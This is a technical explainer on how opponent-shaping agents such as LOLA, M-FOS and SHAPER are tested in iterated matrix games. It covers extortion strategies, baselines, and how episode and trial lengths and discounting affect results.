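# Test environments for opponent shaping and their limitations

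## What opponent shaping is and what a test of it must establish

In opponent shaping, one learning agent tries to influence how another agent learns. It is part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs act in a shared environment and each adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the agent learns by changing that policy in response to the rewards it receives. Most learning methods treat the other agents as part of the environment, but a shaper chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the other agent will learn next.

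Opponent shaping took its present form when Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) published *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, which introduced a learning rule of the same name, usually shortened to LOLA. They wrote "opponents" for convenience, although their method also covers games in which the agents' interests partly coincide, and researchers have kept the term. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* suggests "co-player" as a less antagonistic word. It is also more accurate, since both agents can gain together in most of the games that researchers use for these tests.

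### The prisoner's dilemma and the naive learner

Nearly every test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a small game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player's reward is the negative of their years in prison. The shaper's reward comes first in each cell of the payoff table.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper cooperates** | -1, -1 | -3, 0 |
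| **Shaper defects** | 0, -3 | -2, -2 |

Defecting saves a player a year whatever the other player does. The game therefore has a single Nash equilibrium when played once (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own). In that equilibrium both players defect and get -2, although both would get -1 if they cooperated. A game is called a social dilemma when, as here, each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

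When the game is repeated, a player who remembers earlier rounds can reciprocate, meaning it makes its cooperation depend on the other player's past cooperation. The standard example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns -1 a round, while always defecting earns -2 a round after the first. The infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, including mutual tit-for-tat and permanent mutual defection, and the payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium two learners will reach.

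Left to themselves, simple learners reach the bad one. A naive learner improves its own reward and treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Write $\theta^1$ for the parameters of the shaper's policy, $\theta^2$ for the co-player's, and $V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ for the reward the co-player can expect when the two policies meet. A naive co-player then takes a small step uphill,

$$\theta^2 \leftarrow \theta^2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

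where $\eta$ is its learning rate. Foerster and colleagues ran fifty pairs of such learners on the repeated game and found an average of -1.98 per round, which is defection almost throughout. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged -1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat.

In the formula, the co-player's step depends on $\theta^1$, the policy it has just played against, so a shaper can change the direction in which the co-player learns by changing its own policy.

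### Steps, episodes and trials

A test of shaping needs more than one timescale because learning takes time. A step is one round of moves. An episode is a sequence of steps after which learners may update their policies. A trial is the sequence of episodes over which one co-player learns; some papers call it a meta-episode or a lifetime.

Suppose a trial has four episodes of ten steps each. The co-player starts by always defecting and updates after each episode. If the shaper also always defects, the co-player has no reason to change. If the shaper instead plays tit-for-tat, in the first episode it loses 3 on the first step and 2 on each of the other nine, while the co-player scores -18 in total. The co-player would have scored -10 by cooperating throughout. To keep the numbers simple, assume it learns this after one update.

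| Shaper's conduct | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | -20 | -20 | -20 | -20 | -80 |
| Tit-for-tat throughout | -21 | -10 | -10 | -10 | -51 |
| Tit-for-tat, then defect in episode 4 | -21 | -10 | -10 | 0 | -41 |

Constant defection scores highest in the first episode, by one point, but lowest over the whole trial, by a wide margin. The shaper is therefore scored on its total reward over the trial, although the co-player learns only from the episode just finished. Real naive learners take much smaller steps than this co-player and may need dozens of updates.

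The summed score defines a second game, called the meta-game, in which each move is a whole episode of the first game. Training a shaper usually takes many trials, each with a fresh co-player.

### Two families of shapers

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, sort existing shapers into two families. One works by calculus. LOLA asks what its reward will be after the co-player has taken its next naive step, and it differentiates through that step. Its update is

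$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 \;+\; \delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\right)^{T}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2 ,$$

where $\delta$ is the shaper's own step size. The term on the left is ordinary naive learning. In the term on the right, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ measures how much the shaper gains from each possible change in the co-player's policy, and $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ measures how the co-player's learning step shifts when the shaper's policy shifts. Their product pushes the shaper towards policies that make the co-player learn something useful to the shaper. The price is a good deal of inside knowledge: the co-player's parameters (or an estimate of them from its observed moves), its payoffs and its learning rule. LOLA also looks only one update ahead, and it assumes a naive co-player, which is false when two LOLA agents meet.

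The other family learns the meta-game by trial and error. In M-FOS, introduced in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), a meta-policy picks a policy for each episode, observes how the co-player updates, and is adjusted after the trial according to the total reward. It needs no derivative of the co-player's learning. The agent in *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) is simpler. It holds one policy fixed for the co-player's entire learning run and changes it only afterwards. One version tries random perturbations and moves towards those that scored well. Another follows gradients back through the whole learning run, so the two families overlap. SHAPER, from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024), is a single recurrent network that keeps its internal memory from one episode to the next and clears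 it only when the trial ends.

Khan and colleagues divide that memory into history and context. History is what an agent remembers within an episode, and tit-for-tat needs it to respond to a defection. Context is what an agent remembers across the episodes of a trial, and it lets a shaper detect how quickly its co-player is learning or whether it has stopped. SHAPER keeps both in one network, whereas M-FOS divides them between two, and its context goes back only one episode. The Good Shepherd has no memory of its own and sees the previous joint move only if the game includes it in the observation.

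How much a shaper benefits from memory depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, a shaper with one fixed, memoryless policy can do no better than play at random, because a learning co-player will find a way to beat any other policy. A shaper with memory can change how it plays once the co-player has learned to beat it.

### Four things to establish

A shaper can score well for reasons that have nothing to do with its co-player's learning. Before a result counts as shaping, a test has to establish that

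1. the co-player could learn in that setting;
2. its policy changed;
3. the shaper's conduct over the trial caused the change;
4. a fixed or memoryless strategy would not have done as well.

A test of opponent shaping can't take the co-player's ability to learn for granted. Late in its training, a shaper is an expert playing against a series of beginners. In a game of movement, it may reach everything first, so the beginner earns no reward to learn from while the shaper scores highly. Khan and colleagues found this problem in the Coin Game, a small grid world in which two players collect coins.

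A change in the co-player's policy is harder to detect than a change in its reward. Its reward changes whenever the shaper's behaviour changes, even if the co-player has learned nothing. Its rate of cooperation can also rise without any change in policy, since a co-player that always plays tit-for-tat will cooperate more with a more cooperative partner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a tester can often read the policy directly. A memory-one policy, which depends only on the previous joint action, consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In larger games, where the policy can't be listed this way, the tester can pair early and late versions of the co-player with the same third party and compare what they do.

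Recent work has made it less clear when a co-player has "changed". Weis and colleagues trained sequence models, networks that read the whole record of an episode so far, against a varied pool of partners. These models identified their partners and adapted to them within the episode, with their parameters fixed. A new agent that trained against one of them learned to extort it. The frozen model adapts, but its policy, strictly defined as a function of the full record, stays the same. Designers of a test with such co-players have to define in advance what counts as learning.

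A change in the co-player's policy does not by itself show that the shaper caused it, because naive learners change whether or not anyone steers them. Two naive learners, for example, drift into defection together. A test must therefore compare the result with that of the same co-player, starting from the same policy, paired with a partner that behaves differently. For instance, in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a copy of the shaper that plays its final policy, unchanged, from the first episode onwards.

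The comparison with fixed strategies is the most demanding of the four and the most open to dispute. Balaguer and colleagues tested their trained agent against naive learners in twelve symmetric two-player games. The agent clearly outscored the best of the alternatives, which included tit-for-tat and plain selfish play, only in the prisoner's dilemma. It matched the best of them in the other eleven games, so a high score in one of those games is weak evidence of any special skill at shaping.

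But their own agent is also a fixed policy during the trial, and it does steer learners. Tit-for-tat can do the same because it rewards cooperation. So if a fixed strategy does as well as the agent, that undermines the larger claim usually made for agents such as M-FOS and SHAPER, that they follow a co-player's learning and respond to it, but it does not prove that influence was absent. Always-defect is too weak a baseline for testing that larger claim, and a fair test would use the best fixed policy that training can find for the same purpose. A researcher who claims only that some policy influences learners can reasonably stop after showing causation.

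### Shaping towards cooperation and shaping towards exploitation

None of the four conditions concerns how well the co-player scores. In the invented trial above, both shapers influenced the co-player's learning equally well, but the one that defected in the last episode outscored the one that kept its side of the bargain. That defection lowered the co-player's total from -48 to -68.

The same thing happens with trained agents. Lu and colleagues measured the average per-round rewards below in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The sums add these averages.

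| Pairing | First player | Second player | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | -1.98 | -1.98 | -3.96 |
| LOLA and naive learner | -1.30 | -1.52 | -2.82 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | -0.51 | -2.14 | -2.65 |
| LOLA and LOLA | -1.09 | -1.09 | -2.18 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | -1.01 | -1.01 | -2.02 |

The naive learner scores higher against LOLA than against another naive learner, but it scores lower against M-FOS, below even the -2 it could have secured by always defecting. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the co-player is cooperative enough, then switches between outright defection and something close to extortion. The naive learner's updates are too small to keep up with these switches. Extortion, as William Press and Freeman Dyson defined it in 2012, is a strategy that enforces a linear relation between the two players' rewards, so that the victim still does best by cooperating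 but the extortioner takes the larger share of the gain.

A benchmark that ranks agents by their own reward puts M-FOS far ahead of LOLA against this co-player. Ranking by the sum of both players' rewards still favors M-FOS, at -2.65 to -2.82, because even severe exploitation of a cooperator loses less total reward than mutual defection. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which trained language models as shapers, explicitly counts exploitation as success, testing robustness by whether shapers exploit co-players with different starting policies.

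Cooperation in self-play, where an agent meets a copy of itself, doesn't show that the agent won't extort others. M-FOS cooperates almost perfectly with itself, and Weis and colleagues explain how such cooperation can result from learning to extort. An agent learns extortion by training against naive co-players, and when two extortioners meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation until both cooperate.

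Whether shaping helps or harms the co-player depends on the shaper's objective and on the game. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, M-FOS led every co-player tested to full mutual cooperation when it was rewarded for the average of both players' rewards. SHAPER maximises only its own reward. Naive learners playing against it made a loss in the Coin Game, but earned nearly as much as SHAPER in a larger grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma. Papers therefore need to report the co-player's reward alongside the shaper's, as well as the reward that two naive learners earn in the same game.

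## Setting up iterated matrix games

New shapers are usually tested first on iterated matrix games, in which players repeatedly play a game defined by a payoff table (the matrix). This is because a tester can calculate both players' expected rewards exactly, without simulation, when the game has two players and two actions and neither player looks back further than one step.

### From a payoff table to an exact score

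A memory-one policy has five probabilities, one for each state the game can be in: the start and the four possible outcomes of the previous step, written CC, CD, DC and DD with the shaper's move first. Two such policies have ten probabilities in total.

Those ten numbers determine how play moves from one outcome to the next. Write $x_s$ for the probability that the shaper cooperates after outcome $s$, and $y_s$ for the co-player's. The players choose independently, so the chances that CC, CD, DC or DD comes next are

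$$\big(x_s y_s,\;\; x_s(1-y_s),\;\; (1-x_s)y_s,\;\; (1-x_s)(1-y_s)\big).$$

The transition matrix $P$ has four such rows, one for each outcome. It excludes the start because the game never returns to it. Multiplying the two opening probabilities in the same way gives a row $p_0$ with the probability of each outcome on the first step.

After $t$ more steps those chances have become $p_0P^t$. If the column $r$ lists the shaper's payoffs in the four outcomes, $(-1,-3,0,-2)$ in the prisoner's dilemma, then the shaper's expected reward on that step is $p_0P^t r$. Researchers usually discount, multiplying each reward by a factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, for every step that has passed. The discounted rewards form a geometric series, and its sum has a closed form:

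$$V = (1-\gamma)\,p_0\,(I-\gamma P)^{-1}\,r .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the factor $1-\gamma$ converts the total to a per-step scale. Replacing only $r$ with the co-player's payoffs, $(-1,0,-3,-2)$, gives the co-player's value.

Suppose the shaper plays tit-for-tat and the co-player always defects, with Lu and colleagues' discount of $\gamma = 0.96$. Tit-for-tat opens by cooperating, so the first step is CD and every later step is DD. The formula gives the first step a weight of 0.04 and all later steps together a weight of 0.96. The shaper's value is $0.04\times(-3)+0.96\times(-2) = -2.04$, and the co-player's is $0.04\times 0+0.96\times(-2) = -1.92$. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and get $-1$ each.

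The co-player would gain 0.92 a step by switching to tit-for-tat, but a naive learner changes its policy in small updates, so it moves towards cooperation only if cooperating slightly more often raises its return. Suppose the co-player cooperates once in a run of mutual defection and then goes back to defecting. It first loses 1, getting -3 instead of -2. On the next step tit-for-tat cooperates in return, and the co-player gets 0 instead of -2, a gain worth 1.92 after discounting. The net gain is 0.92, so the co-player's gradient points towards cooperation. Against a shaper that always defects, the co-player would lose 1 by cooperating once and gain nothing later.

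A policy written from the co-player's side lists the co-player's own move first, so its entries for CD and DC must be swapped before they go into $P$. This step is easy to miss in code, and without it a co-player meant to play tit-for-tat repeats its own last move instead. Neither calculation above would reveal the error, because both give the same result with or without the swap. A better check is to have the tit-for-tat co-player open with a defection. The players should then alternate between CD and DC, giving values of -1.53 and -1.47. Without the swap, they fall into mutual defection and the values are -2.04 and -1.92.

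$V$ is a smooth function of the ten probabilities, so a computer can also differentiate it exactly. This gives both the naive learner's gradient and the second derivatives in LOLA's update.

### What each game isolates

Most published tests use one of four games. The payoffs below come from Lu and colleagues, except those for Stag Hunt, which come from Lee and colleagues. The shaper's payoff comes first.

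| Game (actions A and B) | Both play A | Shaper A, co-player B | Shaper B, co-player A | Both play B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | -1, -1 | -3, 0 | 0, -3 | -2, -2 |
| Matching Pennies (heads, tails) | 1, -1 | -1, 1 | -1, 1 | 1, -1 |
| Chicken (swerve, straight) | 0, 0 | -1, 1 | 1, -1 | -100, -100 |
| Stag Hunt (stag, hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | equal, between 0 and 4 |

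The prisoner's dilemma tests reciprocity and the extortion that a reciprocating player can practise. Its payoffs can vary as long as they meet two conditions, which *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out. Defecting alone must give the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Two cooperators must also earn more in total than a lone defector and its victim, since otherwise the players would do as well or better by taking turns to exploit each other. Lee and colleagues meet both conditions with 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim. Compared with mutual cooperation, a lone defector gains 2 and its victim loses 3 under their payoffs, against 1 and 2 in the table. Rescaling can't turn one version into the other, so their raw scores aren't comparable.

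Matching Pennies is a zero-sum game in which the shaper wins if the moves match and the co-player wins if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both players choose at random and average 0, and the co-player loses whatever the shaper earns above that. The players can't both gain by cooperating, so the game can test whether a method does anything other than reward good behaviour.

In Stag Hunt the problem is coordination. If both players hunt the stag, each gets 4, the highest payoff in the game. Hunting it alone brings nothing, so hare is the safer choice. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Extortion has no purpose here because it cannot earn a player more than 4. As Lee and colleagues point out, a player can outscore its co-player only by taking the hare while the co-player hunts the stag, which lowers its own reward by a point. An agent that has only learned to outscore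 its co-player will therefore do worse than one that leads its co-player to hunt the stag.

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A shaper can commit to going straight and wait for the co-player to learn to swerve. LOLA does this after a single update against most random policies, and Lu and colleagues found that it earned 0.94 a step against a naive learner. When two LOLA agents met, both committed to going straight and averaged -85.96 a step, which means they crashed on about 86 steps in every 100.

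Results in this game depend heavily on starting policies. M-FOS normally begins a trial with a random policy, and it then scored -0.94 against LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let it learn its opening policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored about -1.5. The first result may therefore reflect which agent could commit first more than skill in shaping.

The size of the crash penalty also matters. At -100, crashing once in a hundred steps lowers a player's total payoff as much as yielding on every step. Lee and colleagues instead give each player 3 when both swerve, 4 for going straight alone, 1 for yielding and 0 for a crash. With these payoffs, a player risks little by refusing to yield, since a crash is only one point worse than yielding.

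### The Tandem game

LOLA's trouble in Chicken comes from each agent's assumption that the other is a naive learner. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) isolates the same fault in a hand-built example, the Tandem game. It has no repetition and no pair of actions. One player picks any number $x$, the other picks any number $y$, and each tries to make its own loss small:

$$L^1=(x+y)^2-2x, \qquad L^2=(x+y)^2-2y .$$

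Each player benefits from choosing a large number, but both are penalized when the sum $x+y$ is far from zero, so at least one has to choose a smaller number than it would like. Naive learners stop wherever $x+y=1$, and the two losses sum to zero at every such point.

LOLA learners won't stay there. Each raises its own number, expecting the other to respond by lowering its own. If $\alpha$ is the learning rate that each attributes to the other, and is below a quarter, the pair comes to rest where

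$$x+y=\frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ the sum is 1.33 and the losses add up to 0.89, so together the players do worse than two naive learners. (This analysis includes a derivative term that LOLA's original update leaves out. Without it the sum would be 1.25, still too high.) *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) credits LOLA with finding tit-for-tat but still lists its failure to keep stable fixed points as its weakness. The Tandem game takes almost no time to run, and it's a sensible check for any new shaper that differentiates through the other player's learning.

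### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson's extortion strategies belong to a family of memory-one policies that hold the two players' long-run rewards to a straight line, whatever the other player does. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* sets out this result for the infinitely repeated game. Game theorists call such policies zero-determinant strategies, because they work by making a certain determinant vanish. The extortionate ones measure both rewards from the mutual-defection payoff, here -2, and enforce

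$$s_{\text{shaper}}+2=\chi\,\big(s_{\text{co-player}}+2\big).$$

The extortion factor $\chi$ is the amount by which the extortioner's long-term payoff rises whenever the co-player's rises by one unit (*Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*).

With the payoffs in the table, a shaper enforces $\chi=3$ if it cooperates with probability 0.8 after CC, 0.3 after CD, 0.5 after DC and 0 after DD. These are the long-run rewards when it meets co-players that cooperate at a constant rate:

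| Co-player cooperates | Shaper | Co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Never | -2.00 | -2.00 |
| Half the time | -1.36 | -1.79 |
| Always | -0.71 | -1.57 |

The more the co-player cooperates, the better it does, and the shaper gains three times as much. A naive learner that follows its own gradient will therefore move towards the outcome the shaper wants, without the shaper having to make threats or change its own policy.

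Setting $\chi=1$ in the same construction produces tit-for-tat, which gives both players the same long-run reward. Reciprocity and extortion are therefore points on one scale, and a tester can find where a shaper's policy lies on it by running the policy against many co-players and plotting the pairs of rewards.

Lu and colleagues made a plot of this kind for M-FOS. The co-player saw the shaper's next policy and took a thousand gradient steps towards its best reply before playing. M-FOS averaged a reward of -0.71 against it, and the rewards fell close to a line that favoured M-FOS. As far as Lu and colleagues know, no learning algorithm had discovered zero-determinant extortion before.

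That choice of co-player mattered. M-FOS pushes ordinary naive learners' scores below -2, which strict extortion can't do. Under strict extortion, a co-player scoring below -2 would mean the shaper also scored below -2, but the two players' scores never total less than -4. The extra gain comes from the naive learners' slowness, so it disappears against a co-player that replies almost perfectly every time.

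Extortion can also work against people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory games in which human subjects played computer programs. When play was long enough and the subjects knew that they faced a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than a generous one, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. The subjects' behaviour fits the assumption that a co-player simply pursues its own reward. But Lu and colleagues note that an agent aware that its extortioner can also change policy could, in principle, punish the extortioner until it offered better terms, which none of the naive learners in these tests can do.

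### Sampled play and the need for memory

The exact formula requires both policies in full. The alternative is to let the agents play and learn from what they observe, as Khan and colleagues did when they tested SHAPER. Their prisoner's dilemma trials had 100 episodes of 100 steps. The co-player kept a table of probabilities and updated it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how far one update can move a policy. SHAPER had no access to that table and had to infer what the co-player was doing from its moves.

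Lee and colleagues combine exact and sampled methods. Their agents play sampled matches of 20 steps, but the naive co-player then takes an exact gradient step, which requires the shaper's actual policy. The co-player therefore has more information about its partner than most real learners would. Noise in the co-player's learning is one of the main differences between exact and sampled tests, and a shaper that depends on precise timing might do well only without that noise.

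The shaper may also miss some of the experience that drives a co-player's update, because the co-player usually learns from a batch of games played in parallel, while each copy of the shaper's memory follows only one of them. Khan and colleagues averaged the shaper's memory across the batch at every step. This sped up M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference elsewhere, probably because the games in a batch were too alike for the missing information to matter.

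Khan and colleagues obtained the following average rewards per step against 20 fresh co-players.

| Agent facing a naive learner | Prisoner's dilemma: agent, co-player | Matching Pennies: agent, co-player |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | -0.1, -2.8 | 0.9, -0.9 |
| M-FOS | -0.6, -2.3 | 0.8, -0.8 |
| Good Shepherd | -1.0, -1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Another naive learner | -2.0, -2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |

SHAPER's -0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma is close to the maximum of 0, which a player gets only by defecting against a cooperator on every step. Khan and colleagues describe the result as extortion-like, but the co-player's -2.8 is far below the -2 that strict extortion would leave it, and it would have done better by always defecting. The last row shows that these learners can learn to defect against one another, but they evidently don't learn it in time against SHAPER. SHAPER gets the highest individual reward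 of these agents, but the Good Shepherd and its co-player have the highest joint reward, at -2.3 compared with -2.9 for SHAPER and its co-player.

The Good Shepherd scores zero in Matching Pennies because of the same problem as in rock-paper-scissors. It uses one fixed policy, which a co-player can learn to beat unless the policy plays at random. Letting the policy depend on the previous step doesn't help.

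An agent with memory plays heads until the co-player learns to answer with tails, then switches to tails and wins until the co-player catches up, then switches back. SHAPER's score of 0.9 means it matched the co-player's move on 95 steps in every 100. LOLA doesn't use this strategy. In the exact version of the game, Lu and colleagues found that LOLA drifted towards random play against a naive learner, while M-FOS kept drawing the learner back to exploitable policies.

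However, an agent can also score above 0 in Matching Pennies by exploiting a bias in the co-player's play, even if it has no influence on how the co-player's policy changes. To support a claim of shaping, a tester would have to show that the shaper's actions cause the bias to persist. This is fairly easy to examine in the exact version, where the tester can record the co-player's five probabilities after every update. It would also help to compare the shaper with an agent that always plays the best reply to the co-player's last policy.

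Khan and colleagues also tested which kind of memory SHAPER used by clearing its memory between episodes, so that it kept its history but lost its context. In Matching Pennies, its score fell from 0.5 to 0.0 with two-step episodes but did not fall with hundred-step episodes, because a long episode gives it time to learn the co-player's behaviour again. These scores appear to come from training curves, which may be why SHAPER scores only 0.5 here but 0.9 in the main comparison.

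One test in the prisoner's dilemma stopped the co-player's learning after two episodes. From then on, the shaper could no longer influence the co-player, and its best strategy was to exploit the co-player's fixed policy. SHAPER changed its play in response and averaged -0.8, while the version without context kept playing the same way and averaged -1.25. This is better evidence that SHAPER tracks a co-player's learning than a high score against a co-player that never stops learning.

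Scores from the exact and sampled versions of a game aren't comparable, even for the same method. M-FOS earned 0.20 per step against a naive learner in Lu and colleagues' exact Matching Pennies and 0.8 in Khan and colleagues' sampled version. In the exact test, the co-player took plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, and M-FOS read the co-player's policy directly. In the sampled test, the co-player used PPO and M-FOS saw only moves. Episode length also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

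### What matrix games leave out, and what they are good for

A player in a matrix game cooperates by choosing an action called "cooperate". Khan and colleagues object that in most settings cooperation is a pattern of behavior over many moves, and that it is often unclear whether a single move is cooperative. For example, a driver who slows down near a junction may be giving way or looking for a street name. The matrix game removes that ambiguity, so a shaper never has to work out what its co-player is doing, and the co-player has to learn only when to cooperate, not how.

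The policies are just as simplified. In Lu and colleagues' matrix games, M-FOS receives the five probabilities of each player, ten numbers that describe the situation completely, and returns five new ones for itself. No such summary exists for an agent that runs on a neural network, so Lu and colleagues had to redesign M-FOS to work from records of play to apply it to a larger game. The exact formula also no longer applies when an agent remembers more than the last step. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, methods that take a co-player's policy as input received a memory-one approximation whenever the co-player had a longer memory.

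Perhaps the most serious limit is that methods differ in their access to the co-player, which a table of scores doesn't show. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, M-FOS has access to its co-player's policy. Their version of LOLA estimates the policy from observed moves, but it is given both payoff tables and assumes that the co-player learns naively. SHAPER has only its own record of play. If M-FOS beats SHAPER in this comparison, its better information may be the cause. Published results should therefore list the information each agent had, and a tester comparing learning methods should give them all the same information or at least run each without privileged access.

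These games still have advantages. They take little compute, which matters because training a shaper by trial and error requires an enormous amount of play. For the prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues evaluated 1,000 candidate versions of SHAPER in each of 5,000 generations, and each candidate played whole trials. The exact version has no sampling noise, so even a small difference between two scores comes from the policies or their starting points. A reward of -1 doesn't show whether an agent reciprocates or cooperates blindly, but its policy does, because one of the policy's five numbers is the probability of cooperating after the other player defects.

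Tit-for-tat also first emerged from shaping in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where LOLA was among the first methods whose agents learned it by playing each other. When Lee and colleagues repeated the exact experiment with the original payoffs, LOLA pairs averaged -1.04 and naive pairs -1.98, both within 0.02 of the published figures.

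## Choosing episode length, trial length and discount

The exact matrix game never ends, so there is no episode length to choose. Sampled games must end, and in published tests the stopping point has changed both a shaper's score and the ranking of methods.

### Three horizons

The number of steps in an episode limits what the co-player can learn from. A naive learner updates on the rewards of the episode it just finished, so it can't connect a punishment in one episode with its defection in the previous one. The number of episodes in a trial limits how far the co-player's policy can change and how long the shaper can benefit from changing it. The discount limits how far ahead an agent values reward, however long the game lasts.

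The usual discount within an episode is $\gamma=0.96$, which halves a reward's value in 17 steps. A shaper may also discount across episodes by a second factor, $\bar\gamma$. Lu and colleagues set $\bar\gamma$ to 0.99 for M-FOS, which halves the value of an episode's reward in 69 episodes. SHAPER does not discount across episodes and maximises a plain sum over the trial.

Episode and trial lengths vary much more than discounts do. The table includes DUOS, the learned update rule that Lee and colleagues entered in their own tournament, and Reciprocator, an agent from *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024). Reciprocator earns extra reward for responding in kind to the effect of its co-player's actions on its own expected return. It learns alongside its co-player in a single run, without first training on repeated trials.

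| Test | Steps per episode | Episodes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, matrix games | no end (exact values) | 100 |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | 16 | 16 |
| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 100 |
| SHAPER, grid-world matrix games | 128 | 500 |
| DUOS tournament, matrix games | 20 | 50 |
| DUOS tournament, Coin Game | 16 | 16 |
| Reciprocator, Coin Game | 32 | one continuous run |

### When cooperation pays

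With payoffs of -1, -3, 0 and -2, cooperating once against tit-for-tat lowers a player's payoff by 1 immediately and raises it by 2 one step later, so it increases the player's discounted return if $2\gamma>1$.

Comparing whole strategies gives the same answer. Against tit-for-tat, permanent cooperation is worth $-1/(1-\gamma)$. Permanent defection earns 0 on the first step and -2 on every later one, for a total of $-2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Defection is better only if $\gamma$ is below 1/2, and the usual 0.96 is well above this threshold.

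How high $\gamma$ must be to discourage defection depends on the payoffs. With those that Lee and colleagues use, a player who defects once and then cooperates to restore mutual cooperation gets 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. This gives a higher discounted return whenever $\gamma$ is below 2/3.

The margin also shrinks when the reply comes late. If a reciprocating partner takes $k$ steps to answer, the condition becomes $2\gamma^k>1$, which at $\gamma=0.96$ holds only up to $k=16$. In a matrix game the answer always comes on the next step. In a grid world, where agents may have to walk and collect things between encounters, it may come much later. If it takes more than 16 steps, a co-player that discounts at 0.96 has no reason to cooperate, even with a partner that always reciprocates. Raising the discount factor helps with this, but lengthening the episode does not.

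Short episodes cause a different problem. Without discounting, constant cooperation against tit-for-tat earns a total return of $-T$ over an episode of $T$ steps, while constant defection earns $-2(T-1)$.

| Steps | Always cooperate | Always defect | Cooperate, then defect on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | -2 | -2 | -1 |
| 3 | -3 | -4 | -2 |
| 20 | -20 | -38 | -19 |
| 100 | -100 | -198 | -99 |

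Constant cooperation and constant defection score the same in two-step episodes, so a test of reciprocity at that length would give the co-player nothing to learn. Constant defection scores lower than constant cooperation in all longer episodes.

### The last step of an episode

Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects only on the last step earns 1 more in total than one who always cooperates, at every episode length (last column of the table). This is because tit-for-tat has no later step in which to retaliate. Averaged over the episode, the gain is 0.05 per step at 20 steps and 0.01 at 100.

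An agent can gain that point only if it can tell which step is the last. A memory-one policy conditions only on the previous joint action, so after a run of mutual cooperation it must defect with the same probability at step 50 as at step 100. In a two-step episode, however, the policy's separate probability for the opening move distinguishes the first step from the second, so it can open with cooperation, defect after mutual cooperation and gain the whole point. With three steps, it can still gain a quarter of a point on average by defecting half the time after mutual cooperation and continuing to defect once it has started. With four or more steps it gains nothing, and its best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate throughout.

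If all training episodes have the same length, a recurrent network can learn to recognize when the end is near, because its internal memory changes at every step. If both players can do this, each expects the other to defect on the last step. Neither then has anything to lose by defecting on the step before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. In theory, the only equilibrium outcome in a prisoner's dilemma of known length is defection throughout, however long the game.

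An agent with memory can count steps even when its observations omit the time remaining. In the Coin Game, Zhou and colleagues give the time remaining to the networks that estimate future reward, because the same board yields less future reward with two steps left than with thirty. They withhold it from the networks that choose actions, but those networks are recurrent and can easily count 32 steps.

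End effects of this size can matter in a close ranking. In the prisoner's dilemma tournament that Lee and colleagues ran, matches last 20 rounds, and defecting only in the last round can gain a player up to 2 points, or 0.1 per round averaged over the match. SHAPER, which is recurrent, finished 0.03 points per round ahead of M-FOS, which plays a memory-one policy in each match. There is no evidence that SHAPER owed its lead to last-round defections, but the scores alone don't rule this out.

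### The last episode of a trial

Trials can also be too short for the shaper to make up its early losses. In the earlier invented trial with ten-step episodes, tit-for-tat earned the shaper 1 point less per episode than constant defection while the co-player still defected, and 10 points more per episode afterwards. If the co-player needed 20 episodes to start cooperating, the shaper would break even after 22. A tester who stopped at 16 would find the shaper 16 points behind constant defection and might conclude that it can't shape.

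A shaper that discounts too steeply would also learn not to teach its co-player. With these numbers and a trial that never ends, teaching is worthwhile only if $11\bar\gamma^{20}>1$, or $\bar\gamma$ above about 0.89. Lu and colleagues use 0.99, well above this threshold. LOLA has the shortest horizon of all, one update, and Lu and colleagues suspect that this is why it gets less reward than M-FOS against a naive learner.

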